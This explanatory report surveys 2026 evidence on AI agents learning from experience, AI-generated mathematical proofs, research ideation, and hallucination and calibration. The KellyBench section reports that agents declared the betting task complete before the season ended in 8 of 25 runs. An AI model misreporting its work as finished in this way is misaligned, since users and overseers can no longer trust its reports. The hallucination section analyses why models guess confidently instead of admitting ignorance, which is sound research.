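Rising scores do not prove that an agent is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice on the same tasks, once with its earlier experience and once without:

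- gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40% without experience and 55% with it has improved by 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, a gain of 25%.

In one of the benchmark's six areas, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels. Prices, for example, are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may look things up to 15 times per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer lookups. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

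Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, when it had the full record of its work in its context. It gained 18.2% when it had to rely on a notepad. ACE, a system that maintains a collection of lessons, was the most expensive to run and gained only 8.6%. Agents often kept false beliefs they had formed early, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Models from the first half of 2026 could therefore learn somewhat from experience, at least when the lessons were simple facts and the record stayed in their context.

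### Thirty games of Earthborne Rangers

EBR-bench, which Epoch AI launched on 1 July 2026, tests whether models can learn something less simple, the card-based board game Earthborne Rangers. The player explores a wilderness, gets past animals and obstacles, and completes missions. The benchmark uses only the opening segment, which takes an experienced person two to four hours and offers 21 objectives. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played this segment 10 or 30 times in a row, with access to the rulebook, a card database and a map. Epoch AI told them that only the last 20% of the games would count, so they could experiment in the others, and encouraged them to take notes.

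The full record of so many games does not fit into a model's context, so a summary replaces the older part whenever the record reaches a set length, which happens several times per game. In the thirtieth game, the model can therefore use what it learned in the third only through summaries and notes.

Over 30 games, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat, far below an expert human player's score of 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did modestly better than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, models from a year earlier, but only because they started from a higher score.

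Their tactics did not improve much either. Damage in this game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's 24-card deck, and a day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue, which leaves about 15 rounds per day. Someone playing at random loses 3.5 and gets 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 and got about 7.7. The figures fit a simple formula, in which f is the fatigue per round and the player uses up one other card each round:

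- rounds per day = 24 / (1 + f)

If the models had learned to avoid fatigue as well as the expert did, they would have had almost twice as many rounds to pursue objectives.

The models also experimented very little. There are 32 broad types of deck, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Yet each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and Opus 4.8 tried only about a fifth to a quarter as many decks as the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1.

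Epoch AI tried to rule out other explanations for the flat scores. It chose an obscure game so that models would not know it from training. The game involves little spatial reasoning, and models with poor vision could use a text tool to find routes. Informal trials with other harnesses and with code-execution tools produced no significant improvement. To test whether poor notes were the problem, Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of. The guide raised their scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes were part of the problem, but the models still played far worse than the expert. A more detailed guide later had a larger effect.

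The July result was less certain than its title suggests. Epoch AI had run each model only one to three times, too few to rule out a small improvement. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, called the game extremely well constructed but thought the setup for notes and summaries held the models back. It also found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes.

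### Later results on EBR-bench

After the launch, Epoch AI began to measure learning more directly. It took a model's better score from the last two of ten games and subtracted its better score when it played only two games in total. In July, the difference was zero or negative for every model. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives in one version of the test, and other frontier models had gained 2 to 3, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. The exact gains are uncertain because Epoch AI has cut its larger experiments from ten runs to five, but 5 objectives out of 21 is substantial. Extending practice from 10 games to 18 made little difference.

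Scores rose much more. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which lets a player avoid much of the fatigue and slow travel that make the game hard. Earlier models had used the card without realising its potential, while the best of the human testers had found the same trick. Epoch AI has since banned the card. It now says that frontier models play better on average than the median human tester, and sometimes as well as the best. The human testers also had up to ten games to learn.

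A model with a high score may have played well from the first game, so the score alone does not show that it learned by practising. Scores can also rise quickly from one generation of models to the next. In Slay the Spire, another card game, frontier models were winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest by October, though months earlier they could barely beat it.

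### A season of football betting

EBR-bench has fixed rules, so a good strategy remains good. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can adapt when conditions change. Each agent bet on a simulation of the 2023–24 season in English football's Premier League. On each of 120 match days, the agent saw real bookmakers' odds, could improve its program for predicting results, and had to place at least one bet. It then received the results and new data on the players.

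The name comes from the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's money to bet. If p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per pound:

- share to bet = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r

With a 55% chance of doubling the stake, p is 0.55 and r is 1, so the right share is 10%. If the true chance is only 50%, the right share is zero. A bettor who overestimates their chances will therefore bet too much as well as too often.

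Each of five models played the season five times. The table scales the starting sum to £100,000.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 lost everything.

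The task is hard for people too. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, which a bettor has to overcome to make a profit. A person with two years' experience of football models and a week to prepare made 5.1% on 39 bets, though their own model gave a 38% chance of losing money on them. An AI researcher new to betting lost 4.3%. A standard statistical method from 1997 lost 15.4% by Grady and colleagues' own figures, which beats only three of the five AI models, although they conclude that it outperformed all five. One season is too short to rank any of these bettors with confidence.

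Agents could easily have avoided heavy losses, however. The rules allowed penny bets, so an agent that bet a penny on each match day could have lost at most £1.20 of its actual starting sum of £220. One run of GPT-5.4 did reduce its bets to pennies after concluding that it had no advantage over the bookmakers, but most agents kept betting.

Many agents also failed to act on their own analysis. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct program for the Kelly criterion but never used it, because it kept formatting its commands wrongly. It ended that run by accidentally betting about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on a single match. GLM-5 reviewed its own performance three times and correctly blamed its losses on assuming a fixed 25% chance of a draw and overrating home teams, but it fixed neither problem. In 8 of the 25 runs, the agent declared the task complete before the season ended.

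Runs in which the agent kept updating its methods lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs in which it never did. This doesn't prove that updating helped, because the stronger models were also the ones that updated. A checklist that Grady and colleagues wrote with professional bettors to judge each strategy gives better evidence that the models could have done more. Opus 4.6 scored 26.5% on it, and the experienced person scored 73.1%. When Opus 4.6 could read the checklist in advance, its average loss fell to 0.7%, though over only three runs. Giving it more than 30 research papers did not help.

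Newer models have since replaced all five. Skilled people can also lose money in one season, so the losses are not a fair counterexample to the strong claim. A model's failure to run a program it has just written for the purpose is closer to a fair counterexample.

### What happens as the context fills

A larger context should help an agent learn by keeping more of its experience in view, but irrelevant text can make the relevant part harder to use. When a transformer produces a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose one token contains the fact the model needs and gets 20,000 times as much weight as any other. Its share of the total is about 95% in a text of 1,000 tokens, but about 2% in a text of 900,000. Real models calculate many sets of weights and can learn to focus more sharply, so these figures do not predict accuracy, but they show how a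 relevant token's share of the weight can shrink as the record grows.

Training may also contribute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that performance may degrade if a company trains a model on short contexts and then lets customers use it with long ones.

In August, Epoch AI compared two context limits on EBR-bench. A summary replaced older material at 250,000 tokens with the lower limit, and at about 90% of the model's maximum, usually 880,000 to 950,000 tokens, with the higher one.

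| Model | Change in score with the higher limit |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +11.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.3 |

One objective is worth 4.8 points, so the three changes in the middle are each smaller than one objective and may be chance. GPT-5.5 lost nearly three objectives, while Fable 5 gained two and a half. Most of the models tested got no benefit from seeing more of their past, though long contexts did not harm all of them. The comparison measures success in a game rather than how accurately a model recalls facts.

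Summaries can leave out important details, because the model has to decide what matters before it knows what it will need. Suppose an agent fails to cross a river because it has no rope, and summarises this as "the river route doesn't work." When it finds a rope ten games later, nothing in its context will prompt it to try again. Sonnet 4.6's smaller gain with a notepad in Asawa and colleagues' tests suggests that such losses matter, as does the large rise in Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning.

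### Can better memory solve the problem?

One remedy is to let the model search the original record when the summary leaves something out. OpenAI introduced this with Astra in September, as an experimental feature of its coding agent Codex. Astra can find a requirement or test result in earlier messages even if it never noted it. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have "vanquished" an ongoing challenge of long contexts. Anthropic has added a feature called Dreaming, in which agents review past sessions for patterns, according to ampliai's *Claude's self-improving agents, Codex runs in Chrome, and Anthropic's 300MW SpaceX deal*. Searching helps only if the model suspects there is something to find, and the agents in KellyBench ignored even conclusions they had already written down.

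On EBR-bench, models gained nothing from practice in July but as many as 5 objectives in October. This is the best evidence that the limit is receding, because the models still relied on notes and summaries. Doubao's *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks each run for at least 12 hours, also suggests rapid progress. Among models released since September 2025, the speed at which agents improved their work through feedback doubled about every three months. But this is improvement within one long task, and an agent may improve faster there because it is more capable to begin with. It could still start the next task without retaining what it learned.

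Some people argue that larger contexts will make changes to the weights unnecessary, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. They reason that employees often need six months to become useful, so a model that could hold six months of work in its context might learn a job without further training. If a job produced 50,000 tokens per working day, six months would come to more than 6 million, several times what current models can hold. Models would also have to use that much text well, and most of those tested on EBR-bench did not do so even with under a million tokens.

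Patel thinks models will have to store lessons in their weights. He argues that a context that grew with every user and task would become unmanageable, whereas learning in the weights compresses experience, which helps a model apply it elsewhere. He also notes that companies use 30 to 50% of their computing power to run models for customers, and that the models learn nothing from this work, although it reveals the mistakes they make in real jobs. But a company can't rerun a court case or an election thousands of times for training, so a model would have to learn from very few examples, and current training needs far more examples than people do.

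Amodei has said there is some evidence that continual learning, as researchers call this ability, is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that somebody would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In October, Epoch AI still described the improvement in models' learning as modest. The models it tested learned from their notes, without any change to their weights.

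## Can systems produce ideas that nobody gave them?

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a flat drawing can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an answer. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved his conjecture. Research like this requires choosing a question worth asking, finding a method that works, carrying it through to a solution and recognising whether the result matters. The model did not need to do all of this, because Erdős had supplied the question and 80 years of failed attempts had shown that it was worth answering.

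The strong claim requires only that systems solve problems people describe to them. But people who call human imagination the limit also assume that ideas must come from people. That assumption would be wrong if systems could produce good ideas themselves.

### Problems that somebody has already posed

Unsolved problems in mathematics make a good test because there is no published solution to remember and software can check a proof, but it has to be clear that the problems are unsolved. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems of Erdős's. It had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, didn't know about, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains.

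Companies also tend to announce their successes and not their failures, so their announcements do not give a success rate. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, measures one by testing models on 68 conjectures that Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty, and included only those that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

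A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in the same month, but mathematicians already knew the answers to those problems.

Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different harnesses. It solved three more conjectures.

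| Subject of the conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Colouring networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Trees inside networks (Erdős–Sós) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
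| How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. Astra solved two of the conjectures on every attempt, but all 172 attempts at 56 others failed. The 3/n rule for a run of failures implies that its average chance of success per attempt on those 56 was probably below 2%, so repeating the same kind of attempt many more times would have achieved little.

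A better model solved many more of the problems. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. The September score may also understate what Astra could do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit-distance result, whose proof takes 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

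### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

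OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are about 9% of the total. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372, which would be about 6% of the 4,000. Neither percentage is a proper success rate, because the model may have solved other problems. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

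About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some serious errors among those without a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, while Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era in mathematics. These opinions are compatible, because a correct proof can be nearly unreadable.

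The table shows how far people and software had checked four of OpenAI's best-known claims by early December.

| Claim | Date | Proof in Lean | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down | 8 September | Yes | The Lean proof differs from the written one |
| The Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | 6 October | Yes | Outsiders reproduced the Lean check |
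| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | 26 October | Yes, about a million lines | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted it on 10 November |
| The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 | 24 November | In part | No peer review yet |

Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge compared the code and paper versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and found that they did not correspond. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

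The Yang–Mills result covers only half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize, and the other half, the "mass gap", remains open. The five physicists checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, but they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. OpenAI had not published that proof when Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* appeared.

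Even if some of these results turn out to be wrong, AI systems can now solve some important problems that people have stated precisely but failed to solve, though they still fail at most of the ones they try.

### New methods or old ones?

A new theorem can be proved with existing methods. The model that disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture combined existing ideas from several fields without inventing a technique, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, and that experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from a new combination of old ones.

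Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture shows why. Take a graph, meaning n dots with lines between some of them. A tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture, from 1962, is that any graph with more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k dots. The proof goes through every possible order of the n dots and counts the lines that start at the first dot. If the graph has m lines, and some tree with k dots is missing from it:

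- total count = 2m(n − 1)!
- total count ≤ (k − 2)n!
- so m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

A graph with more lines than this must therefore contain every such tree. The inequality in the second line needs a longer argument, but Adamczewski and Bloom call the whole proof surprisingly short and elegant. Counting the same thing in two ways is a standard technique. The idea was the choice of what to count, and nobody had used it to prove the full conjecture in more than 60 years. Whether that makes it a new method depends partly on how "new method" is defined.

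The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten saw great complexity but no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, and thinks that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He expects the mass gap to take much longer because there is no comparable earlier work to build on. His assessment suggests that the model's advantage was partly its ability to sustain long, complex work. The proof about the zeta function is harder to classify. Leech and colleagues note that it contains a new sieve, a tool for studying prime numbers, but that the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

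The Navier–Stokes result led to a dispute over where the approach came from. OpenAI started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium Prize problems. According to the company's account, as quoted by Willison, its agents found a solution in about 88 hours using some 130 billion tokens. The solution allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, credited this approach to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster wrote that he knew of almost nobody else pursuing it. He and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, and Altman said the two approaches appeared to be different.

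The public evidence is not enough to show whether the allegation is true. But even if OpenAI is right, it learned from the rumours that a solution was probably within reach, which is useful to know before spending millions of dollars on a problem that has gone unsolved for 90 years.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Researchers disagree about whether training can give a model new methods. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earned a reward more likely. Since a model can only earn rewards for solutions it already produces occasionally, training might only make those solutions more frequent.

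Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement learning improved the results for one attempt, but with many attempts, in some tests hundreds, the original models caught up and then solved more of the problems.

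Suppose, for example, that an untrained model solves problem A in 2% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 60% of attempts but never solves B.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 1.5% | 30% |
| Average chance of a success in 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach but narrows the range of problems they can solve. By contrast, they found that training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning could teach it new methods.

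One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, especially when the answer is a small whole number. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions among the successes. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted only attempts with both correct reasoning and a correct answer, and the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts they tried. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, so their result depends on that model's accuracy.

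Other studies changed how the models were trained. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It then solved some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt, and it improved most where the original had been weakest. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used made-up operations on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the model had already learned. After practising combinations of two operations with reinforcement learning, the model could also solve longer combinations it had never practised.

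These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in new ways if the training is long enough and the tasks require it. The experiments are from 2025 and used models far smaller than those that now prove theorems. Outsiders cannot test OpenAI's mathematics model in the same way because they do not have a copy from before its reinforcement learning.

The distinction between learning new methods and using existing ones more often also matters less in long tasks. Suppose a proof needs 20 consecutive steps, and the untrained model finds each one 10% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, the model completes the proof in 12% of attempts, even though it could sometimes find each step before training.

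### Research without a proof to check

Most research questions are less precise than a mathematical conjecture. Someone who wants to know why a training method works has to decide what to measure and what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on such questions in July. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results.

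The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers for making no substantial progress on the research questions. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Kirgis and colleagues chose the original authors as graders because ordinary peer review is overloaded and partly a matter of luck. These graders know the question best, but they may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. Two papers are too few for a success rate, and both models are older than the one behind OpenAI's manuscripts. Still, the agents' success at engineering and failure at research fit the results in mathematics, where the models had an exact target and a way to check whether they had reached it.

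Separating a system's contribution from its users' is harder in biology. On 23 September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Reuters, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had been studying the enzyme system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times, 2026). If the group is right, people had already decided that the enzyme system was worth studying and had given Claude some of their findings. Claude could still have contributed something important, but the case would be weak evidence that it can make a discovery from its own idea.

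### Choosing what to work on

FrontierMath Erdős gives models problems to solve, so it doesn't test whether they can find problems themselves. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the right lemmas (intermediate statements) is often much harder than proving them.

Litt's remark also shows that choosing problems and solving them overlap. A model that writes a 199-page proof about the zeta function has to produce many lemmas that nobody gave it. So current systems clearly can generate useful questions on the way to a goal someone else set, but whether they can choose the goal remains uncertain.

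OpenAI's release may contain some evidence that systems can produce ideas nobody gave them. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model itself had generated some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. The company has published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

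The best controlled evidence on choosing research questions comes from two linked experiments on AI research, which used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers to write proposals and had an AI system write others on the same topics. They put all the proposals into the same style so that reviewers could not easily tell who had written them. The 79 reviewers rated the AI system's ideas as more novel, at an average of 5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.8 for the researchers' ideas. But of the 4,000 ideas the system generated on one topic, only about 200 were distinct.

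A proposal can sound original because nobody has noticed yet why it won't work. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas from either the AI system or people. Each project took more than 100 hours, and reviewers rated the finished papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Ratings for novelty and effectiveness fell significantly more for the AI system's ideas than for the human ones. The AI system's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

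This is a reason not to judge AI ideas by how they read, but it is limited evidence about the models of late 2026. The final comparison between the two groups is also less certain than the fall in the AI system's ratings, because there were only 43 projects. Someone would have to repeat both experiments with a current model to find out whether its ideas hold up better.

### Recognising what matters

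One case suggests that a model can produce an important result without anyone noticing, and perhaps without the model identifying it as important. OpenAI's manuscript of 24 November is about how fast a computer can multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in school for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. The manuscript claims that the best possible method needs about n^(9/4).

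To show that no method can be faster, the proof relies on a result about a different problem, checking whether all the items in a list are different. The result concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. It gives a minimum number of gates for a list of size n:

- gates needed ≥ n(log n)ᵃ, for some constant a > 0

For general circuits and problems of this kind, researchers had previously proved only minimums that grow in proportion to n. They had been trying to do better since the early 1970s, and Ryan Williams of MIT compared the subject to a black hole for research. He and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University both spotted the new bound while reading the manuscript. Zamir thinks it could matter more than the result on matrices, and even more than any problem OpenAI had previously solved with AI, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema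 de informática* (2026).

The model mentioned the bound in its summary, but only to explain why the exponent could not be lower. It may have missed the bound's importance or kept to a question about matrices. OpenAI's staff also had the text before anyone else, and Zamir says it is unclear whether any of them noticed.

The bound may still be wrong. The published Lean code covers part of the matrix result but does not fully verify the bound, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. A separate paper with a bound of this kind appeared on 4 December, but other specialists have not yet reviewed it.

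## Do systems know when they are wrong or when a question has no answer?

A mistake like the sign error in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts does less harm if the system warns users which answers to doubt. How useful these warnings are depends on the system's calibration and discrimination. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. It discriminates if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

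A system can be calibrated without discriminating at all. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone distinguish rainy days from dry ones. The table shows three imaginary systems that each get 80 of 100 questions right.

| System | Stated confidence | Calibrated | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
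| Uniform | 80% on all 100 answers (80 right) | Yes | No |
| Selective | 95% on 80 answers (76 right), 20% on the other 20 (4 right) | Yes | Yes |
| Overconfident | 99% on 80 answers (76 right), 90% on the other 20 (4 right) | No | Yes |

Checking the selective system's 20 doubtful answers would uncover 16 of its 20 mistakes. Finding as many of the uniform system's mistakes would mean checking about 80 answers. The overconfident system is nearly as useful as the selective one to anyone who knows its record, because they can read its "90%" as 20%. Past results can correct poor calibration in this way, but they can't supply discrimination that a system lacks. It is therefore a concern that the newer agents in the Princeton reliability study were better calibrated on GAIA but no better at telling their successes from their failures.

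### Why models state falsehoods

Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Plausible falsehoods like these are called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to both main stages of training.

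In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can only know those that appear in the text. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. It has learned that statements about birthdays contain a date, so it produces one, which is almost certainly wrong. For birthdays, the result is:

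- error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here 364 is the number of wrong dates per person, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. If N is 100 million and 20% of facts are seen once, the error rate is at least about 18% minus δ. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know", but it would no longer match its training text, and δ would be large. The result therefore applies to models straight after pretraining. Companies can teach a model to abstain in post-training, the second stage of training, so the result does not show that hallucinations are inevitable in finished products.

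Kalai and colleagues think post-training often fails to teach models to admit ignorance because of how researchers score benchmarks. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

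### Making wrong answers cost something

Their remedy is to add a sentence to the questions in existing benchmarks. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the model's chance of being right, its average score for answering is:

- p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering has an average score above zero only if p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the confidence threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9. A model that is 60% sure should answer at t = 0.5, where it gains 0.2 points on average, but not at t = 0.75, where it loses 0.6.

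The rule rewards discrimination as well as calibration. At t = 0.75, the uniform system in the table answers every question and scores 80 − 20 × 3 = 20. The selective system answers only the 80 questions it is confident about and scores 76 − 4 × 3 = 64. At t = 0.9, the uniform system answers nothing and scores 0, while the selective system scores 40.

The theory has weaknesses. It grew out of a 2024 framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala that, as *Innovation* (2026) notes, defines a fact as any statement in the source texts. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement missing from Wikipedia, even a true one, so the framework is a poor guide to research. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by dividing statements into valid ones and errors, but it takes that division as given.

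The claim that benchmarks cause models to guess is harder to test. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under the usual scoring, but they don't measure how much of the guessing that scoring causes. AI companies, including OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, can reward their models for admitting ignorance however the public benchmarks are scored.

They also acknowledge that three outcomes (right, wrong and "I don't know") are too few. Under their rule, a biography with one wrong date is penalized as much as one that is mostly invented. The rule also doesn't cover answers that are accurate but misunderstand the question, such as one about mobile phones when the user meant landlines.

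### Knowledge and guessing in current models

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of this kind. The original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe, has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. Models have no search or other tools, and their instructions say that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. The test has three measures:

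- accuracy = right answers / all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions without a fully right answer
- net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Losing one point per wrong answer corresponds to t = 0.5. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question. The best score was 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the old version, according to Artificial Analysis.

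Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results for a revised version of the benchmark, which launched in October without the questions that had become too easy. The revised version has 3,000 questions, which makes its scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Some figures in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Hallucination rate |
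|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original (November 2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 (late 2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
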